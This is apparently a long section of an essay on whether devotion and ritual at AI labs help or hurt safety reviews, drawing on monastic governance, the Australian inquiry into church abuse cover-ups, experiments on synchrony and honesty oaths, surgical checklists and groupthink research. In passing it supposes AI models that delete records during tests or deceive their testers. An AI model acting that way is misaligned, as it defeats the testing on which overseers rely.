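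The abbeys' long lives are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. All the abbeys were Benedictine, so the study doesn't compare them with similar monasteries that lacked elections or visits. Abbeys also owned land, had the support of a powerful church and couldn't easily lose their members to a rival. The researchers acknowledge that an abbey's excessive wealth may have invited the outside forces that closed it. They also warn that cohesive monasteries are prone to groupthink, that monks may trust a dominant leader too much and that a lifelong commitment makes it hard to leave. An AI researcher can change jobs in a month, which limits how badly her lab can treat her but also gives her less reason than a monk to stay and fix things.

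A monastery's survival also doesn't measure harm to people who have no vote in it. An abbey can keep good accounts, elect its leaders and last for centuries while children in its care are in danger. In 2007 a senior visitor told Rost and her colleagues that he could not remember any trouble with mismanagement, loss of control or leaders enriching themselves. In early 2010, former pupils of the school at Ettal Abbey, a Benedictine house in Bavaria, reported that monks had beaten and sexually abused them.

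### What the visitors looked for

The German revelations of 2010 made it possible to study the visits more directly. For *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (2014), Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues surveyed Catholic religious communities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland between November 2009 and April 2010, as the scandal was breaking. They asked leaders how much the visits focused on finances and how much on rules and spiritual life. They then checked media reports for sexual abuse and used the leaders' answers to identify other serious violations, such as broken vows and wasted assets.

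A visit normally begins with a church service. The visitors talk at length with the community's leader and then with each member privately. They also take part in daily life and examine the economic situation. They discuss their findings with the leader and present them to everyone. Visits are always announced in advance, so members have time to reflect and perhaps to hide things.

Among the 96 communities analyzed, those whose visits focused on rules and spiritual life had fewer abuse cases and other violations than those whose visits focused on finances. Communities that also used the visits to strengthen members' identity had fewer problems. If these patterns are real, shared devotion and outside inspection can work together. A friar who trusts the visitors and cares about the order may tell them something he would not put in a financial report.

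The evidence on abuse is thin. Only 14 communities had cases, far too few to reliably estimate the full model with its 12 explanatory variables. The results for abuse were only weakly significant, while those for violations in general were stronger. Many of the abuse cases were also decades old by 2010, whereas the survey asked about current visits. Jesuit communities received a visit every 1.2 years on average and Benedictine ones every 5.3 years, but visit frequency was not significantly related to violations in general.

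The rules that make members willing to talk can also protect offenders. The Franciscan rules forbid a visitor to reveal the names of friars about whom he has learned something harmful. A friar might therefore speak freely about a colleague's drinking. But if he reports that a colleague has abused a child, the same secrecy could keep the matter inside the order. The visitors also belong to the order, so they may share other members' instinct to protect its reputation.

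### What the Royal Commission found

Australia's Royal Commission's *Final Report*, published in December 2017, shows what that instinct can do on a large scale. The government inquiry investigated how institutions had responded to child sexual abuse, taking five years and producing 17 volumes. In private sessions, more than 4,500 survivors described abuse at a total of nearly 1,700 religious institutions, according to Catalyst for Renewal's *Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse*.

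Premier Christian News' *Australian probe into child abuse calls for end to Catholic celibacy demands* quotes the commissioners' finding of "catastrophic failures of leadership" by Catholic Church authorities over many decades. People had noticed the danger, and some had reported it. Leaders often knew about it but didn't act. In the diocese of Ballarat, Bishop Ronald Mulkearns moved the priest Gerald Ridsdale from one parish to another after learning that he had abused boys, and Ridsdale abused more children.

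The Royal Commission's *Religious institutions* describes a culture of deferential obedience in the Catholic Church, in which poor responses to abuse went unchallenged. Bishops had senior priests to advise them, but advisers who knew about allegations often did not challenge their bishop's response or try to correct it. Benedict's rule of consultation would not have helped much here, since bishops already had people to consult, and those people deferred to them.

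The commissioners also found that many leaders treated abuse as a sin or a scandal to deal with internally, and wanted above all to protect the church's reputation. No one local held bishops accountable for how they handled allegations. According to the Catholic Herald, the commissioners recommended prosecuting priests who fail to report evidence of child abuse heard in confession, although church law forbids priests to reveal confessions.

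Like the Catholic Church, the Jehovah's Witnesses in Australia kept abuse allegations secret. They had files on 1,006 alleged abusers going back to 1950, and the commissioners found no evidence that the organization had reported any of them to the police. Its elders investigated accusations themselves. If the accused denied the abuse, the elders required a second witness, which a child abused in private can almost never provide. The elders' sincerity in applying this rule, which came from scripture, made it harder to question.

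These findings don't show that religious devotion causes abuse. Of the survivors who told the inquiry about religious institutions, 62 percent named Catholic ones, but the Catholic Church also ran many of the country's schools and orphanages. Survivors chose to come forward, so they are not a random sample. Ormerod (2023), a theologian, notes that the inquiry exposed abuse across Australian society. The commissioners also examined sports clubs, detention centers and the armed forces, where people can protect an institution without theological reasons.

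The inquiry is much better evidence about what happens after someone raises an alarm. McPhillips, who examined its public hearings, emphasizes that church leaders knew of the danger to children and failed to protect them. Devotion contributed in at least two ways. Subordinates deferred to men they considered holy, and leaders believed that a scandal would damage something sacred. An executive who thinks the world's safety depends on his lab could similarly justify hiding a flaw if disclosing it would help a careless rival.

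The Benedictine tradition of consultation, elections and visits also failed to keep children safe at New Norcia, a community in Western Australia. The inquiry's analysis of claims found that about a fifth of the priests there between 1950 and 2010 were alleged abusers, the highest share among the orders of priests it surveyed. New Norcia was small, so a few men could change the figure a great deal.

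### Who could criticize what

The groups differed in what members could challenge and in which outsiders came to inspect them. The table interprets five well-known cases and can't show how often people used their rights.

| Group | Criticism of the leader | Challenge to founding beliefs | Inspection by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneida | Rare and mild | No accepted route | No regular inspection |
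| Synanon | Allowed in the Game, but with little power to overrule him | Dederich changed them himself | Mostly reporters, lawyers and police |
| Benedictine abbeys | Monks advise and elect the abbot | No accepted route | Visitors from the same order |
| Jesuits | Representation, and an admonitor for the general | No accepted route | Superiors from the same order |
| Australian Catholic dioceses | Advisers could object but often did not | No accepted route | Little independent scrutiny before public inquiries |

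Where leaders escaped effective criticism, as at Oneida and Synanon, the group's fate depended heavily on one man. The abbeys could replace a bad abbot when he died or his term ended, and they could call in outside visitors when a whole house went wrong. These checks probably helped the abbeys last, but they did much less for people whom neither the monks nor the visitors paid attention to.

Founding beliefs were almost always exempt from criticism. People joined because they held those beliefs, and a monastery could not regularly reconsider the existence of God and remain a monastery. So internal criticism, however frank, tends to correct departures from the creed but not errors in it. When members at Oneida criticized Charles, they listed his faults but did not question complex marriage.

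It is easy to choose cases that fit this pattern once their outcomes are known. Some communes with unaccountable leaders must have harmed nobody, and historians have less reason to write about them. A fair test would classify many groups by their rules for criticism and then follow them over time. The survey of religious communities came closest to this, but its results on abuse rest on 14 cases.

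The comparison supports the critics' worry that an AI lab's staff may debate methods well but leave the mission unexamined. An employee who argues with Amodei about a launch is challenging him in a way few members of Oneida could challenge Noyes. But if she argues that the lab should stop building frontier models altogether, the experience of these groups gives little reason to expect devoted colleagues to judge her argument well.

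She may need a hearing from someone outside the lab. A reviewer from another lab, or from the same circle of people worried about AI, would be like a Benedictine visitor, able to understand the work and win the staff's trust but probably sharing many of their premises. A public inquiry is more independent and can compel people to produce documents. Australia's had both advantages but began decades after much of the abuse had taken place.

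## What experiments show ritual does to attention, obedience and honesty

People chose to join Oneida, Synanon and the Benedictines, so we can't tell from their history how much ritual changed members and how much they were like that already. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding at random who performs a ritual, so that any difference in behavior between the two groups is probably due to the ritual. Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers. The two best-known studies of surgical checklists did not assign anyone at random, but they cover working professionals whose mistakes can kill patients.

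### A weaker reaction to one's own mistakes

When someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a small negative voltage within about a tenth of a second. Psychologists call this signal the error-related negativity and think it reflects both the detection of the error and how much the error bothers the person. Hobson, Bonk and Inzlicht (2017), in *Rituals decrease the neural response to performance failure*, tested whether a ritual would strengthen or weaken it.

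One group of students in Toronto spent a week at home practicing a fixed sequence of gestures, which included taking slow breaths, raising their fists above their heads and tapping the table ten times. A control group spent the same amount of time at home touching blocks that moved around a screen, in no set order. The researchers never called the gestures a ritual. In the laboratory, the students then pressed one key when they saw an M and another when they saw a W, over 760 trials. The M appeared four times as often, so they got used to pressing its key and made mistakes on about a fifth of the Ws. Halfway through, they performed their gestures or touched the blocks again.

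Among the 22 students in the ritual group, the average error signal shrank from −4.9 microvolts before the gestures to −1.2 afterwards, while it stayed at about −2.2 among the 26 in the control group. If the ritual had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

The result may mean that the ritual made mistakes less upsetting, in which case a researcher at an AI lab who felt calmer about her own errors might admit them more easily. However, the students in the ritual group didn't report feeling any less anxious, which counts against this interpretation. The ritual may instead have made the students less alert, since the signal is thought to prompt people to take more care. But the ritual group made no more errors than the control group, and a later brain signal linked to consciously noticing an error didn't change, which both count against a loss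 of alertness.

The effect is also uncertain. The ritual group started with a larger signal, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal, and after the ritual the two groups did not differ significantly. The slow breathing may have relaxed the students by itself, as Hobson and colleagues acknowledge. The word "error" also appeared on the screen after every wrong key press, whereas a researcher who misreads a test transcript gets no such message. The experiment does not show whether ritual makes people worse at finding errors that nobody points out.

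### Moving in step

The students in Toronto performed their gestures alone, whereas OpenAI's employees chanted together. *Synchrony and Cooperation* (Wiltermuth and Heath, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on acting in unison. In the first, 30 people walked around a campus in groups of three, either in step or normally. They then played a game in which each person secretly chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned the most if all three chose 7, but a person who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned almost nothing. In the first round, those who had walked in step chose 5.4 on average, compared with 3.6 for the others. This difference was no longer significant in later rounds. Those who had walked in step also reported more trust in their partners.

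In two further experiments, with 96 and 105 people, participants wore headphones and moved plastic cups or sang along to "O Canada". In some groups everyone heard the song at the same tempo, while in others each person heard it at a different tempo and so moved and sang out of time. The last experiment ended with a game in which each player could keep tokens or put them into a common pot that benefited everyone. Players who had acted in unison contributed more, and they kept contributing in later rounds, when the out-of-time groups gave less. Singing together raised contributions as much as singing and moving together. Acting in unison made people feel they were on the same team, but it didn't make them happier.

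Other researchers have found similar effects. *Let's Dance Together* (2013) repeated the basic design and added groups told to work together to move in time. Synchrony with this shared goal produced the most cooperation. Working together to move in time resembles a company ritual more closely than hearing the same song by accident does, because employees who chant together know they are doing it together.

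The main concern about this research is that participants may have behaved as they thought they should. *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (2022) reports that most published studies did not adequately prevent experimenters from influencing the results, and that several replications with better controls failed. In the same paper, people who had not moved in unison with anyone predicted how synchrony would affect them, and their predictions closely matched the published findings. So participants may feel closer after moving in step partly because they expect to. A chant at a company party could also work through expectation, in which case any other activity that staff believed would unite them might work just as well.

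Even if the effect is real, cooperating in these games differs from catching a flaw. The number game requires all three players to go along, because one who holds back spoils the result for everyone. In a safety review, a single reviewer who refuses to go along may be enough to keep the group from making a mistake. Trust helps if it makes a reviewer willing to show colleagues a strange result, but it does harm if it makes her assume they have already checked.

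### Requests to do harm

In *Synchronous activity boosts compliance with requests to aggress* (2012), Wiltermuth went on to test whether the same bond would make people do something unpleasant for a partner. Participants performed a task alongside a confederate, someone secretly working for the researcher, who later asked them to help inflict a blast of noise on another group. People who had acted in synchrony with the confederate were more likely to comply than those who had acted out of time or had not needed to coordinate. They also felt more emotionally connected to the confederate, which statistically explained part of the difference.

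In the procedure described in Scientific American's *Acting in Unison Stirs Up Aggression*, participants moved cups to music, then chose what another group would hear during its own session. One option was a loud burst of static. In a companion study, Wiltermuth gave people live pill bugs, and those who had moved in sync were more willing to follow instructions to kill them. Medical Xpress (2012), which covered both studies, noted that synchronized movement is also central to military training.

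These experiments suggest that synchrony makes people more willing to do what a partner asks, but not that it makes them cruel. If a colleague asks for help delaying a launch, that willingness could make the delay more likely. The effect on safety depends on who makes the request and what they want, which fits the conditional view that devotion can improve or damage safety judgment. The pattern is more troubling when the leader who organizes the ritual also decides whether to launch, because an employee who feels close to that leader may find it harder to refuse a request to skip a test.

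The victims of the noise were also outsiders. Zarkesh complained that Anthropic's culture encouraged a low opinion of competitors, and a ritual that bound staff together could make it easier to disregard people elsewhere. But a burst of static is a minor harm, and choosing it for strangers might have seemed like a joke, so the experiment is weak evidence that an engineer would help release a model she thought might kill people.

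*The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony* (2020), a review of this research, lists lower group creativity, conflict between groups and harmful obedience among the costs of synchrony. Lower creativity may matter more to a lab than the noise blasts. Someone has to imagine how a model could deceive its testers before anyone can test for it, and a group whose members have started to think alike will imagine fewer ways.

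### Anger at changing the script

Stein, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *When Alterations Are Violations*, studied how people react to changes in rituals. An AI lab would face such a change if it had made its safety review a ceremony, with the whole team reading the same list of dangers aloud before each launch, and somebody proposed rewriting the list because a new kind of model had made half of it obsolete.

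In one experiment, 803 online participants imagined that their work team sometimes performed a chant before an important client meeting, and that their boss banned it to save time. In one version, the chant was a formal ritual that had to be done the same way each time and represented the team's values, while in the other it was informal and meant little. The ban made people angrier when the chant was a ritual. Their anger averaged 2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.2 when the chant was informal.

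People also resisted changes they agreed were improvements. The researchers asked 90 Jewish and 96 Muslim participants about a proposed law requiring a medical professional to perform circumcisions in a hospital. About 84 percent thought this would be safer for the child. Jewish participants, whose ceremony has more fixed steps, were still angrier at a member of their own religion who supported the law than at one who opposed it (3.1 compared with 2.3). Muslim participants were about equally angry at both. The two religions differ in other ways, so the amount of ritual may not explain the whole contrast.

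In the largest study, participants learned that someone had changed between zero and six items on the Seder plate, a set of symbolic foods for the Jewish festival of Passover. Among the 731 Jewish participants, the first change caused most of the anger and later ones added little. Those most committed to Judaism reacted about twice as strongly as the least committed. If the same is true at a lab, the most devoted employees would object most to rewriting the list of dangers, and a small correction might provoke nearly as much resistance as a complete revision. A safety team might therefore do better to make its changes all at once.

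But the anger can also protect a safety process. The boss in the first experiment banned the chant to save time, which is also the most likely reason for an executive to cancel a safety review. If staff treat the review as sacred, they will resist an executive who wants to drop it as well as an engineer who wants to improve it. Whether losing the review or failing to update it is the greater danger depends on how quickly the technology changes. A fixed ritual might suit a process that has worked for 30 years, but last year's checklist may be badly out of date for a new AI model.

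Stein and colleagues suggest that leaders who want to change a procedure could make it feel less ritualistic, for example by separating the physical steps from the organization's values. A lab could tell staff that the review is meant to find flaws and that the list is a draft anyone may correct. It could also change the list on a regular schedule, so that changing it becomes part of the routine.

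The reactions were mild, often below the middle of the scale, and most participants were responding to imagined events. The paper also attracted scrutiny because journals have retracted other papers by one of its authors, Francesca Gino, over data problems. Her co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers, that she did not collect or analyze any data for this one. They also report that they found the raw data for every study and, in their own audit, found no problems that would change the conclusions.

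### What an oath has to say

A lab could also ask staff to swear that they will report honestly. An oath is a fixed recitation, but taking one alone and only once is not a full group ritual. Earlier experiments on honesty oaths had mixed results, and fraud and failed replications had cast doubt on some of them. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, therefore tested 21 oaths in a single study of 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States.

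Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income. The researchers took 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by lying. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, gives the wording and results for every oath, and the table shows some of them.

| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
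|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to report the final income from the task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Promise sworn on one's honor | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Plain promise, made to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

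Compared with no oath, ten of the oaths clearly raised the share of income people reported, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. These model estimates differ slightly from the raw averages in the table. The most effective oath named the exact act it covered. Oaths that appealed to honor, character, empathy or trust had no reliable effect. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that specific wording makes it harder for people to tell themselves they aren't really lying.

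This is a warning for labs that rely on general declarations. An employee who promises to care about safety can leave three odd test runs out of her report and still think she has kept her word, perhaps because she has decided the test software was faulty. She would find this harder if she had just typed, "I have listed every run in which the model deleted a record." Typing the oath also seemed to help. The most effective oath raised the share of income reported by 12.6 percentage points when participants retyped it, but by only 5.0 when they ticked a box.

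The case for specific wording is weaker than the table suggests. None of the 20 more elaborate oaths beat the plain promise once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Predictions by researchers who had helped design the study also had almost no correlation with how the oaths ranked. A lab should therefore test its own wording instead of relying on an executive's sense of what sounds inspiring.

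Other experiments suggest the benefit is modest. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combined several studies and found a smaller effect than earlier reviews had. In one of those studies, the oath made people more dishonest. The paper also found that committing to another person had no effect on honesty. If this is true more widely, loyalty to a colleague or a chief executive can't replace a commitment to telling the truth.

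In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the proportion of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56 to 41 percent when future managers could sign an oath to tell the truth, though the evidence for this overall drop was weak (p = 0.07). The oath reduced selfish lies much more than lies that benefited both sender and receiver. At a lab, leaving out a bad result can seem to benefit everyone, since colleagues get their launch and the company stays ahead. A devoted employee may be more tempted by that kind of lie than by one that only makes her richer.

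IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) quotes Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the megastudy's authors, who thinks oaths may be especially useful when employees report information that is hard to verify. Safety testing produces information of this kind. But an oath only works on people who know the truth and are tempted to hide it, so it would not correct someone who sincerely believes that a flawed model is safe.

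### When a checklist becomes a recitation

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. Before anesthesia, just before the operation and at the end, team members confirm aloud that they have completed certain steps. Some items prevent particular mistakes, such as forgetting to give antibiotics. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* explains that the checklist is also meant to get people talking and to flatten the hierarchy of the operating room, so that a nurse finds it easier to correct a surgeon. A team can turn the checklist into a ritual by reciting the answers without checking them.

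In a study published in 2009, Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing about 3,700 patients before its introduction with about 4,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and *Surgical checklists* gives the relative reductions as 47 percent for deaths and 36 percent for complications. Health authorities in many countries then made the checklist compulsory. In a 2014 study, Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after the checklist's introduction. The death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change that could easily have been chance, and complications hardly changed.

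If the checklist had cut deaths by 47 percent in Ontario, it would have saved about 33 lives in every 10,000 operations. The actual fall was about 6. Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap:

- **Teams may not have really used it.** Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but a completed form doesn't prove that anyone looked. Suppose a team forgets the antibiotic in 5 of 100 operations. If a nurse answers "yes" from habit every time, compliance is 100 percent and the checklist catches none of the five mistakes.
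- **Ontario had less room to improve.** Its death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, a study of a hospital in Chile where the odds of death fell by almost 30 percent, suggests that the checklist helps most where care has not yet reached a high standard.
- **Ontario's researchers may have looked too soon.** They compared three-month periods just before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. Teams may need longer to change how they talk to each other.
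- **The first result may have been too good.** The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements and the attention of the researchers may account for part of the fall.

Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, found that the benefits varied. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reported a 62 percent reduction in deaths with a checklist adapted for heart surgery. In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by a relative 36.6 percent after hospitals adopted the checklist, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024). Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely explanation.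 But the checklist was part of a wider national safety program, and other parts of that program may have contributed to the decline.

A checklist probably helps when it changes what people do, and making it compulsory doesn't guarantee that. A lab that requires ten signatures before a launch could have the same problem. If each signer assumes the other nine have read the test results, the form will be complete, but the three odd runs will still be in an unread appendix. A manager could check for this by occasionally planting a false entry in the report and seeing whether anyone objects.

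### From strangers to colleagues

Most participants in the experiments were students or online volunteers with no shared past, while people at a lab have worked together for months or years. A ritual might affect colleagues less if they already trust each other, or more if it reminds them of a mission they care about. *Work together, move together* (2025) found that cooperation and rapport make people more likely to synchronize their movements, so if the staff of one lab chant more enthusiastically than the staff of another, they may have been closer before they started chanting.

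The rituals in the experiments also differ from those at AI labs. The experiments on walking and singing bear more on OpenAI's chant than on Amodei's talks. Both the talks and the chant carry a message about AI, while the experimenters mostly used gestures and songs with no relevant message. This let them isolate the effect of the form, but the message may matter most at a lab. Burning an effigy of a deceptive AI might remind people to look for deception, and an experiment whose ritual has no such message could not detect that effect.

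It is also unclear how long these effects last. The effect of walking in step faded within a few rounds of a game. Oaths worked slightly better just before people reported their income than earlier in the session, and researchers did not test the participants again a month later. A lab can repeat a ritual, but repetition might strengthen the effect or turn the ritual into an empty habit. Isabel Thielmann, who co-wrote the oath study, cautions in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that the results are hard to generalize even to real tax returns.

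The findings on oaths probably transfer best, because people writing safety reports are also expected to tell the truth about something others can't easily check. In the tax game, the most effective oath raised the share of people who reported honestly from about 0.69 to 0.82. Suppose, generously, that an oath at a lab raised the chance that a reviewer who notices a flaw speaks up by the same amount. In the earlier model, with ten reviewers who each have a 0.2 chance of noticing the flaw, the lab's chance of catching it would rise from 0.77 to 0.83. That is a useful gain from an oath that takes a few seconds to type, but the tax game involved only small sums, and an engineer with $40 million in stock has a stronger motive to stay quiet.

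None of these experiments used a safety review as the task, but a lab could run one that does. It could hide known faults in a set of test reports and randomly assign reviewers to recite a general pledge, type a specific statement or do neither. It could then count how many faults each group found, and how many people still reported them after a respected colleague called the results harmless.

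## Whether committed members speak up or stay silent

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Irving Janis's theory of groupthink predicts that in a close-knit group she will often keep quiet to preserve agreement, but the psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model predicts that the most loyal members will object when they think the group is harming itself. Both theories have some evidence. Much of the conflict between them disappears if we distinguish between suggesting an improvement, objecting to a plan that colleagues cherish, and reporting the organization to outsiders.

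### Janis's theory of groupthink

Janis built his theory from American policy disasters. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research, lists the original four: the failure to defend Pearl Harbor, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis compared them with two decisions that turned out well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up to the disasters.

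Janis's model starts with a cohesive group that has little contact with outsiders, a leader who promotes a favorite option, and no methodical way of making decisions. He later added that the members think alike, face high stress and have low self-esteem. Under these conditions, they want agreement so much that they stop criticizing. They feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents and mistake silence for consent. They censor their own doubts and pressure anyone who voices one, while self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information from the group. As a result, they consider few options and ignore the risks of the one they prefer.

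Several of these conditions exist at AI labs. Anthropic's staff share many beliefs, can't discuss their work freely with outsiders and feel they are in a race. But it matters which conditions distort judgment, because a lab could change how it runs a meeting far more easily than it could make its staff care less about one another.

Janis thought cohesion mattered most, but his cases are weak evidence because he knew how each decision had turned out when he looked for symptoms. Esser reports that Philip Tetlock and colleagues were more systematic, comparing published accounts of ten decisions with a description of an ideal case of groupthink. They agreed with Janis about which of his original seven cases fit. But when they tested the causal chain, faults in organization and procedure strongly predicted the pressure to agree, while cohesion had little effect. The jury in the carmaker John DeLorean's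 drug trial met most of Janis's conditions but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers who studied the jury mainly credited its methodical procedure.

### Cohesion, threat and leadership

Laboratory experiments provide even less evidence that cohesion keeps people silent. Experimenters made groups cohesive by, for example, putting friends together or telling strangers that their personalities matched. In Carrie Leana's experiment, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, and two other teams found the same. People may find it easier to disagree with friends because the friendship will probably survive the disagreement.

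Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, pooled the experiments and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. Esser adds that their data, from nine laboratory studies, suggest that cohesion may do harm in large groups and when it rests on members liking each other rather than on commitment to the task or pride in the group. Mullen and Copper, in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, looked at performance in general and found that cohesive groups did slightly better, mainly because of commitment to the task. So a lab has less to fear from staff who care intensely about testing models than from staff who are very reluctant to disappoint their friends.

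Most of these groups were students who would never work together again, and some may hardly have felt like groups. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) tried to build cohesion by giving groups labels and having members discuss what they had in common. They also told some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if the group performed badly. Cohesive groups facing this threat made poor decisions, but so did loosely connected groups under no threat. In a follow-up experiment, threatened groups did better if they had a ready excuse for failure.

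These results suggest that cohesion is most dangerous when bad news would embarrass the group. Bad news is more embarrassing for a lab that calls itself the safest in the industry than for one that doesn't. Its managers could make such news less embarrassing by telling staff that every frontier model has serious flaws and that testers who find none have probably missed some. The researcher whose model deleted its own record in three runs would then be reporting something her colleagues expected, and they wouldn't need to defend the lab's reputation against her.

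The evidence against directive leaders is more consistent. In several of the experiments Esser reviews, groups whose leaders pushed their own views or had a high need for power shared fewer facts and considered fewer solutions, although in one study such groups considered more alternatives. In Leana's experiment, groups tended to accept a solution that their leader announced early, but their members privately agreed with the group's choice less than members of other groups did. A chief executive who wants to know what people think about a launch should therefore speak last. Amodei gives his views first and then takes questions in his talks to the whole company, but those talks are not meetings to decide on a launch.

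It also matters whether quiet members secretly disagree. Clark McCauley, whose work Esser summarizes, reexamined six decisions he counted as groupthink. In two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members went along in public while doubting in private. In the other four, members had come to believe in the plan. An anonymous poll might have revealed the doubts about the Bay of Pigs, but it would not have exposed the shared blind spots in the other four.

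Devotion to a leader can cause trouble even when colleagues don't much like each other. Bertram Raven argued that President Nixon's advisers lacked team spirit and that loyalty to Nixon held them together. Janis disagreed, pointing to friendlier relations among a core group of five. Paul 't Hart found a similar pattern in the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. He thought the officials had complied in advance with what they believed Reagan wanted, so nobody had to order them to keep quiet. These are interpretations of two political scandals, but they support the worry that employees devoted to a chief executive may never test whether an objection would be welcome.

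### Why loyal members sometimes object

Packer set out his alternative in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). He accepts that people who identify strongly with a group usually conform to its norms more than others do. But he divides nonconformity into dissent, where a member challenges a norm to change it, and disengagement, where a member withdraws from the group. A member who cares a great deal about the group may accept a quarrel if the norm seems to be damaging it, while one who cares little has no reason to risk a quarrel over the group's mistakes and can drift away.

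*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies of whether committed members speak up. In the first, people recalled past disagreements in their groups, and those who identified strongly with their group said they had spoken up for its sake. In two experiments, participants thought about how a norm could harm either their group or individuals. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals. The last study found the same pattern in the opinions people expressed in what they believed was an online chat room.

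Packer (2010), in *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent*, reports on a sample that partly overlaps with that of one of these experiments. He told 145 University of Toronto students that 84 percent of their fellow students either tolerated plagiarism or wanted limits on free speech on campus. Some then listed ways this attitude could harm the university, and the rest listed ways it could harm individuals. All of them then rated from 1 to 6 how willing they were to dissent publicly, for example by giving a speech or writing to a student newspaper.

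Among students who had considered harm to the university, willingness to dissent was 0.31 points higher for each extra point of identification on a six-point scale. Among those who had considered harm to individuals, it was 0.15 points lower for each extra point, but that difference could easily have been chance.

This contrast matters for an AI lab because most of the people its products might hurt don't work there. A loyal researcher has a motive to object if the three odd runs could lead to a scandal that ruins the company, but loyalty to the company gives her no such motive if a launch would make it richer and hurt only strangers. Devotion to a safety mission could give her one, since hurting strangers would betray what the group stands for. Group Processes Lab's *Research Program* (2013), Packer's summary of his work, cites other laboratories' studies in which committed members dissented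 when their group failed to live up to its ideals.

Another limitation is that Packer asked students to think of harms, whereas employees have to notice them on their own. He accepts that strong identifiers are generally motivated to see their group in the best light, which could make them less likely to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of lukewarm employees but only 20 percent of devoted ones would see that a launch could damage the lab. If 30 percent of the lukewarm employees who see the danger object, and 50 percent of the devoted ones do, then 12 percent of all lukewarm employees object, compared with 10 percent of all devoted ones. Devoted employees would be more willing to object to a danger they saw, but fewer of them would object overall. Packer thinks identification may also make members more vigilant about threats to the group, in which case devoted employees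 would object more often. The experiments can't show which effect is larger at a company, because they only asked students to rate their own willingness to speak out about plagiarism.

People who identify strongly with a group may also wait too long to speak up. Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, explain that under Packer's model they stay uneasily silent until their discomfort becomes overwhelming. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) supports this with a survey of working adults, in which identification with an employer was associated with constructive deviance (breaking the organization's rules in order to help it) only among people who felt a high level of discomfort. A researcher who sees three strange runs out of 200 two weeks before a model goes on sale might not yet be uncomfortable enough to speak.

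A leader whom everyone considers ethical could make this worse. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* proposes that such leaders listen to employees, improve the organization's norms and convince people that those norms are legitimate, so employees feel less conflicted and are less likely to break rules to help the organization. That would often be good, because better norms need less challenging. But an employee who trusts Amodei's conscience may feel no discomfort about a launch merely because he approved it.

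Dissent can come from personality as well as loyalty. In the Toronto sample, students who were both open to new ideas and conscientious were more willing to object. This held regardless of their level of identification and whether they had thought about harm to the university or to individuals. A lab that wants to hear about risks to outsiders might get more from hiring curious and thorough people than from making its current staff more loyal.

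### Suggesting an improvement

Commitment most clearly helps when an employee wants to suggest a better way to do something the group already values. Ruan and Chen (2021), in *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, combined 40 studies and found that people who identify with their organization speak up more. The strength of the link depended partly on common method variance, a distortion that can arise when the same person answers all the questions. For example, someone who is proud of her employer may also like to describe herself as outspoken. Sidorenkov, in *Associations of employees’ identification and citizenship behavior in organization*, reports a similar problem in research on helpful behavior at work, where the results depend strongly on whether employees, colleagues or supervisors rate the behavior.

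Jung and Choi avoided some of this problem in a study of 455 cadets at a South Korean military institute. Cadets rated their own identification with the school. About 15 days later, another cadet in the same company rated how often each of them made recommendations, suggested new methods and gave opinions that others disagreed with. Identification predicted speaking up with a standardized coefficient of 0.28, after controlling for how well cadets got on with their commander and how supported they felt. Someone at the 84th percentile for identification would be, on average, at about the 61st percentile for speaking up. The effect is moderate, and each cadet's rating for speaking up came from a single peer.

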